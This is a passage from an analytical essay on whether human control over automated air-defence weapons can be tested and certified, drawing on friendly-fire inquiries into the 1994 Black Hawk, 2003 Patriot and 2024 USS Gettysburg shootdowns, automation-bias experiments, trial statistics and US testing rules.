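On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The F-15 pilots, who were patrolling a no-fly zone, flew past the helicopters, mistook them by sight for Iraqi Mi-24s and fired. Humans were in the loop throughout and chose the target themselves, and the missiles worked as the pilots intended.

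The fighters had been in service for years. An AWACS aircraft, a flying radar and command post, was on duty to provide threat warning and control for all aircraft in the operation, including the Black Hawks, according to the GAO, the investigative arm of the US Congress. TWZ's *Tragic friendly fire incidents are nothing new in modern air warfare* recounts that the AWACS crew knew the Black Hawks were in the area, but the fighter pilots did not. The pilots twice told the AWACS crew that they had failed to identify the helicopters electronically, but nobody warned them. The day's flight orders contained no details of the helicopter flight, according to The National Interest's *Tragedy*.

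According to Aviation Safety Network's *Wikibase Occurrence # 77656*, the Air Force investigation faulted the pilots for misidentifying the helicopters and the AWACS crew for failing to intervene. It also found that the electronic identification systems had not worked and that Air Force leaders had not properly integrated the Army's helicopters into the operation.

Scott Snook, an Army officer who had been a victim of friendly fire, wanted to explain how so many competent people had let this happen. In *Friendly Fire*, he calls the mechanism practical drift, "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". Planners write procedures for an operation in which units depend closely on one another. On most days the units hardly meet, and each adopts habits that suit its own work. Nothing goes wrong, so the habits become normal. When the units do meet, each expects the others to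 follow the written procedure.

Over northern Iraq, the written rule required fighters to sweep the zone before any other aircraft entered it, but Army helicopters often went in first on their own missions. Inside the zone, the helicopter crews also kept using a transponder code that the fighters' orders reserved for aircraft outside it. Both habits were convenient and had done no visible harm. Because of them, the F-15 pilots expected no friendly aircraft and received no friendly reply to their query.

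Better testing of the F-15 or its missiles would not have helped. Bench-testing the identification equipment might also have found nothing, because a transponder can work perfectly while sending the wrong code. A joint exercise with helicopters and fighters flying together under everyday conditions might have exposed the mismatch. Senior officials saw little need for such preparation. Eflein, in *A Case Study of Rules of Engagement in Joint Operations*, quotes Air Force Secretary Sheila Widnall, who wrote in 1993 that peacekeeping flights had needed no special training programmes and that "pre-mission briefings are sufficient".

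Drift is easier to explain after an accident than to detect beforehand, which weakens Snook's explanation as an argument against certification. Every large organisation departs from its written procedures somewhere. Most departures do no harm, and some correct a bad rule. A commander who had listed every informal practice in the operation in March 1994 would still have had to guess which ones were dangerous. Even so, drift gives a reason to doubt old approvals. If an examiner had approved the procedures when the operation began in 1991, the approval would have covered procedures that the units no longer followed by 1994.

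### The faults that Patriot's testers had already seen

Patriot is the US Army's main air-defence missile system. In its semi-automatic mode it fires only when an operator authorises the shot, and in its automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that gives the Pentagon independent advice, still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused damage or deaths. But the designers had made the system largely automatic to handle heavy missile attacks, and Iraq never mounted one. Over 30 days, the batteries had to distinguish nine missiles from friendly aircraft that flew some 41,000 sorties.

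The same machine can look reliable in one war and dangerous in another. Patriot batteries wrongly engaged friendly aircraft twice in 41,000 friendly sorties, or about once in 20,000, though this rate is rough because some aircraft never flew near a battery and others passed several. But the batteries made only 11 engagements in total, so those two errors were 18 per cent of them. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and the batteries had engaged them all, the same two errors would have been about 0.2 per cent of engagements. An operator in 2003 therefore had far more reason to doubt a missile alert than an operator in a heavy attack would have, even if the software was equally accurate in both cases.

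The machine also had faults that engineers could have fixed. The Defense Science Board found that the system for identifying friendly aircraft "performed very poorly", and said this was no surprise because the same problem had appeared in many training exercises. The panel was puzzled that nobody had found the will to fix it. It also found that data links among air-defence units were so weak that a battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield.

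The battery that shot down the Tornado mistook it for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Register (2004) quoted a British government account that listed the failure of the aircraft's identification system, an inexperienced American crew that relied heavily on technology, and a lack of equipment that could have helped the crew recognise the aircraft. The British accident summary also criticised the software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which were very broad because the programmers had based them on missile types from all over the world. Testers could have checked for this fault by flying ordinary jets past a battery on likely return routes.

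After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any shot, so they left the system in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, where they could not fire until somebody made them ready. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, describes how electromagnetic interference then produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries from battalion headquarters ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare for a possible shot. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its seeker near the expected target, where there was no ballistic missile, and found the F/A-18.

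Commanders had added a human step to strengthen control, and taking that step caused the weapon to fire. An examiner would have found that a person had to act before the weapon could fire, as Article 36 would require. But the officer who acted either did not know or did not remember that the step would fire the weapon.

Hawley traces the problem back several decades. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s designed to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use automatic mode. Crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War because the engagements were too fast and complex for people to control each step. Despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly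 aircraft, the Army left the war confident in the system. It then gave operators less training and assigned less experienced people to the batteries. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning about automation in air defence. More than a decade later, a specialist on the Army's investigation told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq.

The crews' training also didn't match the job. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), an Army briefing acknowledged that Patriot officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years and that some of the skills they needed to follow other air traffic had weakened. Hawley adds that the training rewarded rote drills, so crews had little practice in questioning the system's output. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully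 automated system". Regulations had long required "positive human control", but he found that developers and users considered the requirement met with little more than "a warm body" at the console.

Official bodies disagreed about where the fault lay. According to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report, US Central Command blamed the Tornado's transponder and said that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. That may be true, but it does not show that the crew had control, because a crew can follow its drill and still lack the information to tell a friendly jet from a missile. In the F/A-18 case, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer at battalion headquarters because he had not aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this was hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

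The Army's operational tests after 1991 had produced some of the same kinds of incidents, Hawley writes, and tests of software upgrades were still producing them in 2017, particularly when events departed from the script. This is evidence that tests can reveal a loss of control, but also that revealing one may change nothing. For a bad result to have an effect, the authority that receives it has to refuse approval, restrict it, or pay for a repair.

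After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific permission. The units did not fire again in that war. The rule protected friendly aircraft, but Hawley notes that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a crew to get permission. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board recommended a less drastic change, giving operators more oversight and control of major actions, supported by new software, displays and training.

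### A certified ship in the Red Sea

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles at F/A-18s that were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed its target after the two crew members had ejected, and both survived. The other missed by one or two aircraft lengths. The Gettysburg, like the Vincennes, used Aegis. TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* reports that it was also the first cruiser of its class to have gone through a deep modernisation, with major upgrades to its air defences.

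The Navy's approval in this case covered people as well as equipment. According to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025), a senior official told reporters when the Navy released its investigation that fleet commanders certify ships to deploy only if the ships have the crews, training and equipment for the mission. The accident is therefore evidence against the view that certifying the crew along with the weapon would be enough, at least if the certificate is as general as this one.

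The ship's crew mistook the jets for anti-ship missiles like those the Houthi movement in Yemen had been firing at the strike group. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that observers on the Gettysburg believed all friendly aircraft had already landed, and that the crew had tagged the two jets as "unknown". The ship's equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had been failing for weeks, as had Link 16, the network over which ships and aircraft share their positions, but the crew believed both were working properly.

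TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the people on watch did not know the identification system was down. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the radar aircraft overhead was having problems too. When someone radioed "Stop shooting at us", the strike group's watch officer did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes.

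Part of the trouble was that the Gettysburg had operated with the carrier's strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the accident. It had taken no part in planning that day's strikes on Yemen, although it was responsible for the group's air defence. According to Air Force Times, an official complained to the investigators that the group's joint training at sea had lasted only two days, which left no time to find out what didn't work and try something else.

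Investigators blamed the captain most and called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". The public summary by U.S. Fleet Forces Command (2025) cites a lack of integrated training, of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and of cohesion across the strike group. It does not mention software. But TWZ reports that officials told reporters the fault in how Aegis worked with the identification system affected ships across the fleet. They also said the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the accident correcting Aegis deficiencies. The Navy blacked out many of the investigation's conclusions, so outsiders cannot check how the investigators weighed the captain's judgement against the equipment.

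Testers could probably have found the software fault before the accident, because it was not specific to the Gettysburg. A trial of the cruiser alone might have missed it, so they would have needed to connect the ship to aircraft and the rest of the network. The crew already knew the equipment was unreliable, because it had broken down repeatedly during the voyage, but that knowledge did not reach the people who needed it that night. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk that had built up in the strike group from the state of its equipment and the skill of its crews.

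The two Aegis accidents offer opposite lessons about trust. In 1988 the display was right but the crew did not look at it, while in 2024 the crew relied on systems that had failed. Drilling sailors to believe their consoles would have made an error like the first less likely and one like the second more likely. Hawley argues that trust in automation has to depend on the situation, and that crews learn from experience when to trust it. A crew with seven days in a strike group has had little chance to learn this.

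Published inquiries from other countries are rarer and harder to rely on. In January 2020 an Iranian air-defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran, killing 176 people. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air-defence systems, discusses the case alongside those of the Vincennes and Patriot. Iran's investigators reported that the crew had moved the unit without realigning it, which made the airliner appear to come from a different direction, and that an operator then fired without permission. Canadian officials rejected this account as incomplete. If Iran's account is right, a factory test would have found no fault in the unit, but a simple alignment check after each move could have prevented the error.

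### The same advice to different people

The possible causes of an accident are hard to separate, but an experiment can hold some of them constant. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries for automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice that they were told came from a human analyst or an AI system, and could change their answer. The researchers also varied whether they described the adviser as highly competent or less so. They registered their predictions in advance, which makes it harder to present a pattern found afterwards as one they had expected.

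How much people relied on the AI system depended on what they already knew about AI. People with the least experience were slightly averse to the machine's advice. Automation bias appeared among those with a little knowledge, then levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. The difficulty of the task, general trust in AI and the way the adviser was described also affected reliance.

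This supports the emergence argument's premise that control depends on the people as well as the machine. The operators in a test might question a system's bad advice, while another group accepts it. The shape of the curve also suggests that a short introductory course could do harm if it took operators from no knowledge to a little and stopped there. Hawley's account of Patriot crews who learned to trust the system fits that pattern, although the experiment did not involve them.

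The researchers could assign the advice at random, but not the participants' backgrounds. People who know a lot about AI may also differ in education, age or caution, any of which could affect how they respond to advice. Most participants were also civilians answering a survey under no threat of attack. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) comes closer to the military case by comparing people at the US Military Academy with the general public. The academy's group had better-calibrated views of AI and was less prone to automation bias, which the paper takes as a sign that training can help. It also warns that an accident may result from a decision high in the organisation rather than from an individual operator's bias. The Army's decision to run Patriot in automatic mode is an example.

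### Context or machine

The critics' reading fits the Black Hawk case best. The fighters and missiles worked, and the helicopters were shot down because several units' habits no longer matched their orders or each other's habits. The engineers' reading fits the Tornado case best, since a working identification system or narrower criteria for classifying a target as a missile might well have prevented the shot. In the other American cases, both readings are partly right. Neither the false track in 2003 nor the order to take the launchers off standby would have harmed anyone without the other.

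To certify a weapon, an authorised body needs to know which contributions to an accident it could have found beforehand and what it could have demanded, more than which of the two was the real cause. It could have required a transponder gate that follows the aircraft, an identification system that works in exercises, and a warning on the console that making a launcher ready will fire it. Each would have increased the crew's capacity for control. The body could not have tested for the gun battle around the Vincennes, or for the particular mix of broken equipment, tired habits and mistaken beliefs on the Gettysburg. At most it could have required crews to practise with failures of that general type.

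Hawley writes that human-factors specialists can predict very well what kinds of errors will occur with a system, but very poorly when they will occur or how many there will be. If so, an examiner could reject a design that makes a known kind of error likely, but could not promise that a crew will keep control on a given occasion or say how often it will fail to.

Accidents cannot provide that rate either, because they are a selected sample. Nobody convenes a board of inquiry when a crew correctly holds its fire. More than 30 American surface warships took part in the fighting around the Red Sea, and this section's evidence from that campaign comes from one of them. The Patriot figures, unusually, include successes, but nobody knows how many times an operator stopped a bad engagement, or how many times a battery wrongly classified a jet that then flew out of range. Selection can also hide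 failures, because the armed forces have a strong reason to investigate when their own pilots die, but much less reason, or ability, to find out whether a weapon hit the wrong truck in enemy territory.

A few accidents disprove the claim that people will always control an approved weapon, but they do not show that approval makes little difference, because weapons that armies rejected or repaired after bad trials do not appear among the accidents. Similarly, to learn whether short joint training makes a friendly shootdown more likely, investigators would have to study the other ships that had trained as little as the Gettysburg and never fired at a friendly aircraft.

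## How much can testing before deployment show about control in use?

Accident inquiries leave out the occasions when a crew kept control. Testers can count those too, because they plan the trials in advance and record every result. They can also repeat a trial with one condition changed, which no board of inquiry can do. But the crew, the orders and the enemy in the trials may not resemble those in the next war.

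### What testers can measure

Engineers can measure much of a weapon's capacity for control with ordinary instruments. For the coastal battery, a test plan might include the following.

| Element | How to measure it | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Stop command | Send it in every mode and at every stage of an engagement, with and without jamming, and time the slowest response | Whether the crew will see a reason to send it |
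| Display | Compare what the radar measured with what appeared on the screen, and when | Whether operators look at it and believe it |
| Time to act | Time the interval from a track's first appearance to the last moment at which a stop still works | How much of the interval orders and workload use up |
| Limits of area and time | Fly targets across the boundary, let the clock run out, feed in a false position | Whether the commander chose sensible limits |
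| Loss of communications | Cut the link and see whether the battery holds fire or carries on | Whether that default suits the situation |
| Records | Reconstruct an engagement from the logs alone | What the operator was thinking |

A stop command's longest delay matters more than its average delay. A command that usually arrives in half a second but takes three seconds on a crowded network will be late when the crew is busiest.

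Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, distinguish direct control, such as an operator's ability to override the machine, from indirect control, which is how much people can trust the system's performance. The stop command gives direct control. Limits on area and time mostly give indirect control, because the commander sets them and then relies on the weapon to stay within them. Test results matter most for indirect control, because a commander who can no longer intervene has little else to rely on.

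Testers can also measure what a crew understands. In the 1980s the engineer Mica Endsley developed a method for doing this with fighter pilots. Testers freeze a simulated engagement without warning, blank the screens and ask the pilots which aircraft are where and what will happen next. Such a pause in an exercise could reveal that an operator believes a climbing aircraft is diving.

It is harder to score whether the crew exercised control, because only trials in which the machine is wrong can separate judgement from reflex. If testers plant an error in one trial out of ten, they need 590 trials to get 59 informative ones. Planting errors more often would reduce the number of trials, but it would also make the crew more alert. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for rare double jumps, a task meant to resemble watching a radar screen, and found that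 they missed more jumps after the first half-hour. A test in which operators expect an error every few minutes does not reproduce the job of watching a quiet coast for months.

### Proof, simulation and live trials

In formal proof, also called formal verification, engineers specify a property the software must always have and check mathematically that no input can break it. They might prove, for example, that the battery can never fire without an operator's command. Trials can't give that assurance, because they only sample the possible inputs. But a proof covers only the property that somebody thought to specify. The Patriot battery that shot down the F/A-18 would have satisfied the property in this example, because an officer's order came before the launch. An engineer who had tried to prove a stricter property, that bringing a launcher to ready can never by itself cause it to fire, would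 probably have found the danger without a field trial.

Proof also suits some parts of a weapon better than others. Engineers can define exactly what it means for a firing circuit to stay open, but not what an airliner looks like to a radar, so they cannot prove that software trained on examples will always recognise one. Even a proof that the battery never fires at anything outside its permitted area assumes that the battery's position reading is correct, and an enemy can falsify that reading by faking satellite navigation signals.

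Simulation lets testers stage events that would be too dangerous or expensive with real aircraft, such as forty missiles arriving among airliners. If a computer model stands in for the crew, testers can run thousands of raids overnight, but their findings about control then depend on that model. Raids with real people at the consoles must run in real time, so testers can run far fewer of them. In both cases, the simulation contains only what programmers put in it. A simulator that always supplied clean radar data would never have produced the false track in the F/A-18 case. If the crew trained on the simulator that the testers use, they may also have learned patterns that exist only in the simulator.

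Live trials add real radios, weather, worn connectors and tired people, and they can reveal faults between connected systems, like the one on the Gettysburg. But live trials are few, and safety rules limit the risks they can include. Range officers would not let a battery in automatic mode aim live missiles at an airliner full of passengers, and the crew knows that it is not under real attack.

Testers can learn more by combining these methods and running the same raid live and in simulation. If the results agree in several different conditions, testers have some reason to trust the simulator in conditions between those tested, but much less reason to trust it outside that range.

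### The American testing rules

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, sets out the country's testing rules for autonomous weapons. However a weapon is procured, its developers must verify and validate the hardware and software and test the weapon in realistic conditions. The aim is for it to work as expected "against adaptive adversaries", meaning opponents who change their tactics when they see what works. The tests must include repeated cyberattacks and an analysis of unanticipated emergent behaviour.

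Several rules concern capacity for control. The weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area that its commander and operators intend. If it can't, it must end the engagement or request operator input. The interface must be easy for trained operators to understand and must show them the state of the system, and they must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

The directive also requires developers to retest any system modified after its first operational tests, to check that its critical safety features still work. If a modification creates a new operating state, testers must examine how the weapon behaves in it, and a change in how the weapon moves between states may require repeating operational tests of the whole system. Patriot's combination of automatic mode and launchers on standby should have had such a test, but in 2003 commanders had changed the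 procedure, not the software. The directive partly covers that situation by requiring the forces to monitor whether changes in the operational environment call for more testing.

The directive defines failure broadly, to include human error, faulty interaction between people and machine, jamming, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". A programme that counted only software crashes would fall short. For weapons that need senior approval, officials must also verify before fielding that the interface, doctrine and training have been "demonstrated" to allow appropriate human judgment under current or reasonably expected rules of engagement. This requirement is closer to the human-factors researchers' approach than to testing the machine alone.

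The directive requires testing to give "sufficient confidence" and developers to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", without giving numbers for either. It makes a senior official responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but sets none itself. It also does not state how many crews must take part in the demonstration or how the testers should choose them.

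Tests must also confirm that programmers can quickly reprogram the weapon's autonomy algorithms on new data. Quick correction is valuable in a war, but each correction produces a version of the software that the earlier trials did not cover, which makes it harder to accumulate evidence.

The rules are under revision. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year. On 13 August, *DoW Issuances*, the official list of directives from the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense), still showed the January 2023 version. The deadline was 3 September, and a newer text may have replaced that version since.

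Informed observers disagree about how much the update matters. Michael Horowitz, who helped write the previous administration's policies, told Breaking Defense that there was "a lot more continuity here than change". The memorandum calls for testing and gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security. Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to the defense secretary that the order to remove barriers to rapid deployment, together with the short deadline, raised serious questions about safety. He asked how the department would protect its own forces if the revision shortened testing.

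According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), a Senate committee's draft defense bill specifies testing criteria and requires that operators be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and return it to manual control. The bill would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for checking that weapons work in realistic conditions against adaptive adversaries, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds. Realistic trials need ranges, aircraft and crews, so the cut could weaken testing even if Congress passes stricter criteria.

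The rules may also miss some important software, because the directive applies only to weapon systems. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. Otherwise, testers could examine a missile thoroughly without testing the program that selected its target.

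### Fifty-nine clean trials

Suppose testers run *n* independent trials in which the battery makes an error that the crew ought to catch, and the crew catches it every time. If the crew's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when *p* is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

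| Clean trials | Failure rate they support, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 59 | Below 5% |
| 299 | Below 1% |
| 2,995 | Below 0.1% |

The 95% confidence level describes the test method, not this particular crew. If crews missed 5% of errors, fewer than one test programme in 20 would produce 59 clean trials in a row.

Testers need more trials if the system fails even once. To support a failure rate below 5% with one failure, they need 93 trials, and they must have chosen that number in advance. The formula no longer holds if they stop as soon as the results look good, or if programmers repair the software after a failure and the testers count earlier successes toward the new version.

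Whether these rates are good enough depends on how often the battery has a chance to make an error. In 2003, Patriot made about one error in 20,000 friendly sorties. To show that the battery does better, testers would need about 60,000 passes by friendly aircraft without an error.

The formula also requires the trials to be independent, and trials with the same crew are not. If one crew catches 59 errors, the testers still know little about other crews. Suppose six crews do ten trials each, and half of the variation in the results comes from differences between crews. By a standard correction for grouped data, the 60 trials give about as much information as 60 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or 11, independent ones. The bound rises from 5% to about 24%. Testers who want to know about crews in general therefore learn more by adding crews than by adding trials with the same crews.

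Those crews should also resemble the ones that will use the weapon. People at the US Military Academy were less prone to automation bias than the general public, so a trial with hand-picked officers could make an interface look safer than it is. A fairer trial would draw crews at random from ordinary units after their usual training. Even then, the testers would lack agreed criteria for adequate supervision.

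### Two hundred and sixteen combinations

So far all the trials have taken place in one set of conditions. Suppose the army wants to test three levels of crew experience, three sets of rules of engagement, four tempos, three levels of clutter in the sky, and communications that either work or don't. That makes 3 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 216 combinations, which would require 12,744 trials at 59 clean trials each. A team that ran ten trials every working day would need about five years, and programmers would have changed the software more than once in that time. The trials would also only show a failure rate below 5% in each combination.

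Even this much testing could miss failures in some combinations. If crews failed 5% of the time in all 216 combinations, about ten combinations would still show no failures in 59 trials by chance.

Testers can cut the number by making assumptions.

| Approach | Trials | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Test each combination separately | 12,744 | None about how combinations are related |
| Test 12 combinations that include every pair of settings | 708 | No failure depends on three particular settings at once |
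| Draw trials at random from all the combinations | 59 | Only the average matters, and war will have the same mix |

Pooling all the combinations into one random sample requires the fewest trials but reveals the least about individual combinations. Suppose crews always fail in one combination and never in the other 215. The average failure rate is then below 0.5%, so the battery meets a requirement of "below 5%". But 59 random trials have about a 76% chance of never including the bad combination, so the testers would probably approve the battery without knowing that crews fail in it.

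Testing pairs is a sensible compromise, because many faults need only two conditions to coincide. Twelve well-chosen combinations can include every pair of settings, such as a new crew with heavy clutter, at least once. But testing pairs can miss a failure that needs three conditions, as the invented timings used earlier for the coastal battery show. A new crew can judge two missiles with 90 seconds' warning or one with 70, and a practised crew can judge two with 70. Trials of those three cases would cover every pair of the difficult settings, and the crews would pass them all. A new crew facing two missiles with 70 seconds' warning would still fail, because it needs 40 seconds to judge them and has only 30.

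A statistical model lets testers use results from one combination to learn about another. The simplest version gives each setting its own effect on the chance of failure and adds these effects together. For this grid, it estimates 11 numbers instead of the 216 that separate testing estimates. It assumes, for instance, that heavy clutter makes failure more likely to the same degree for every crew. Statisticians can add terms for combinations that interact, but each term needs more data, and someone has to suspect the interaction first.

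Testers can also learn more from each trial by recording how many seconds the crew had to spare, not only whether it succeeded. If a crew takes 12 seconds on average and its times hardly vary, a few dozen trials give good reason to think that it will rarely need 20. This inference assumes that the slowest decisions follow the same pattern as the rest. But human response times often include a few very long ones, when somebody misreads a label or argues with a colleague, and an airliner's survival depends on those.

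### Conditions that an enemy chooses

All these bounds apply to future engagements only if they resemble the trials. Suppose the crew misses 1% of errors in a quiet sky and 20% in heavy clutter, and one trial in ten has heavy clutter. The testers will find an average failure rate of about 2.9%. If six in ten wartime engagements have heavy clutter, the rate will be 12.4%, even though neither the crew nor the machine has become worse. Testers who keep separate results for each level of clutter can recalculate the average for the new mix, but not if it includes a condition they never tested.

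The White House memorandum makes a related distinction between reliability, which it defines as performing as required "under given conditions", and robustness, which it defines as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". Fifty-nine trials without a failure are evidence of reliability, but they are evidence of robustness only if the testers deliberately varied the conditions, and then only over the range they tried.

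In the example, an attacker who learns that clutter confuses the crew can create clutter in every raid and raise the failure rate to 20%. The attacker can find a weak point without knowing the test results, by probing the battery with cheap drones and watching what it does. Attackers have less reason to create well-tested conditions, because the army has probably repaired the faults it found in them. Untested conditions may therefore be more common in combat than in a random selection of possible raids.

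The enemy may want the battery to hit the wrong target. Gallego's letter warns that adversaries could manipulate hastily fielded weapons into causing friendly fire or civilian deaths, so that host countries restrict American access to their bases and airspace. An adversary could thus deliberately cause a failure that would almost never happen by accident.

Testers can respond with a red team, a group that plays the enemy and may try whatever it likes. This is a practical way to meet the directive's requirement for adaptive adversaries. A good red team finds failures much faster than random trials do, because it goes back to whatever nearly worked. But the rule of three does not apply to its results, because its attempts are not a random sample. If the team makes 59 attempts and never fools the crew, the army has learned only that this team, with its knowledge and time, did not find a way.

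### Why failure proves more than success

Testers can refute a claim of control with far fewer trials than they need to support one. Suppose crews must miss no more than 1% of the battery's errors. Testers need 299 trials without a miss to support the claim that a crew meets this requirement. But two misses in the first ten trials are already strong evidence against it, because a crew that met the requirement would miss two or more errors in ten trials less than 0.5% of the time.

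To find out whether the design is at fault, testers can make everything else as favourable as possible. They can give the best crew a single track, a clear sky, working radios and a warning that the track will be false. If the crew still can't stop the engagement in time, its training and orders are not to blame, and a tired crew in a crowded sky is most unlikely to do better. People therefore cannot control this weapon during an engagement, though a commander might still control it in advance by restricting where and when it operates. Engineers may be able to repair the fault, for example by showing the track earlier.

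Success in the same favourable trial proves very little. Testers could instead find the hardest conditions, show that even a new crew copes with them, and infer that crews will cope with anything easier. This works for a quantity such as time, since a crew that can judge a track in 15 seconds can also do it in 50, but not for conditions that have no clear order of difficulty. An outside command post can correct a crew's mistake or use up the time the crew needed to avoid one. A quiet sky makes each track easier to judge, but after weeks of quiet the crew may have stopped checking.

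## Can the crew and the weapon be certified together?

If a good result with one crew is little evidence of how another will do, an army could approve the battery together with the people who will operate it, rather than by itself. The certificate would cover a particular combination of machine, crew and procedures, and would lapse when that combination changed enough. Mary Cummings, an engineer who flew F/A-18s for the US Navy before she became a professor of robotics, has argued for certification in two forms, and only the later one covers the crew.

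### From better than people to good enough together

In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Cummings argued that governments should demand "meaningful human certification" instead of meaningful human control. She found "meaningful human control" too vague because it could mean launching a weapon from thousands of miles away or watching it until impact. She also doubted that people in combat have much control. Even someone paying full attention needs about half a second to see a problem and react, and pilots under time pressure tend to overlook relevant information. One of her examples was the 1994 Black Hawk shootdown, in which a government investigation counted 130 human errors.

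Under Cummings's replacement, a senior decision maker would certify that a target is legitimate and under what conditions. Manufacturers and armed forces would then have to prove that the weapon is "significantly better than humans in similar circumstances" at identifying the target, responding to unexpected events and respecting the rules of engagement. They would do so under international standards that nobody had yet written. She also wanted to end the American practice of indemnifying weapons manufacturers against battlefield accidents.

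Cummings thought the Tomahawk cruise missile already met this standard against buildings and bridges, which it can hit from over 1,000 miles away more accurately than a pilot. But accuracy doesn't protect against a bad choice of target. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists, because the CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates for a Yugoslav warehouse about 500 yards away.

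Approving targets is a form of human control. An official who approves a target makes an informed choice in time to prevent the attack, and in the Technology and Society article Cummings herself called deciding in advance the "most meaningful form of human control" over offensive weapons. Target approval is also not certification in the usual sense, because the official must repeat it for every target. Only the proof of performance resembles an aircraft's type certificate.

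In 2019 Cummings believed that no weapon relying on machine learning could supply that proof against moving targets. She showed image-recognition software misidentifying a school bus, a scooter and a fire engine when they lay at odd angles. Image recognition has improved greatly since then, so an examiner would have to test the current software. The proposal doesn't depend on those examples, but it does require a test that works, and she acknowledged that engineers did not know how to test such systems for errors.

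A weapon could pass a performance test without anybody controlling it, because an error rate doesn't measure whether people could have changed the outcome. Suppose human crews misjudge 3% of tracks and a fully automatic battery misjudges 1%. Over 10,000 tracks, the crews would make 300 mistakes and the battery 100. If one of the battery's mistakes were to fire on an airliner, nobody could have stopped the shot.

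The average also doesn't show how the mistakes are distributed. Different crews tend to make different mistakes, but every battery with the same software will misread the same signal. An enemy who discovers that signal can cause the error wherever the army has deployed these batteries.

Someone who shares Cummings's view could reply that the victims of the 200 extra mistakes gain nothing from a person having been in control. That is a strong reason to prefer the more accurate weapon, at least where the measured error rates hold up in war. It is also a reason to care less about control, but it doesn't establish whether anyone has control.

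At a 2021 NATO workshop in Berlin on meaningful human control of AI-based systems, HFM-322, Cummings asked whether the human and the machine together are good enough in the context of use. In 2019 she had compared the machine with people, but this question requires the examiner to assess them together. It also changes the standard, because a team that beats the average crew may still not be good enough for a coast beneath an air route. Since the standard depends on context, a team can be good enough in one place and not in another.

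The workshop called for certifying human-machine teams and held that such certification cannot be static. It also proposed a measure of how long a system can safely run without oversight, and displays that would warn people during use.

There is good evidence that examiners need to test the crew and the weapon together. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) pooled 106 experiments in which people worked with AI systems, and found that the combination did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, and the combination tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people. An army therefore can't assume that a crew and a battery that do well in separate tests will do well together.

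The same finding is a problem for an examiner who only counts errors, because if the crew makes an accurate battery slightly less accurate, removing the crew would reduce the count. To certify control, the examiner would need a separate requirement, such as a minimum share of the machine's errors that the crew must catch in time.

### Qualifications that expire

For decades, airline pilots have needed a separate qualification, called a type rating, for each model of aircraft they fly. Before a new model enters service, pilots from the regulator evaluate it and decide what training it requires. To earn the rating, a candidate takes a ground course, practises in a simulator and passes a test with an examiner. In the European Union the rating lasts a year, after which the pilot has to pass another check. Pilots may not carry passengers unless they have made at least three take-offs and landings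 in the past 90 days.

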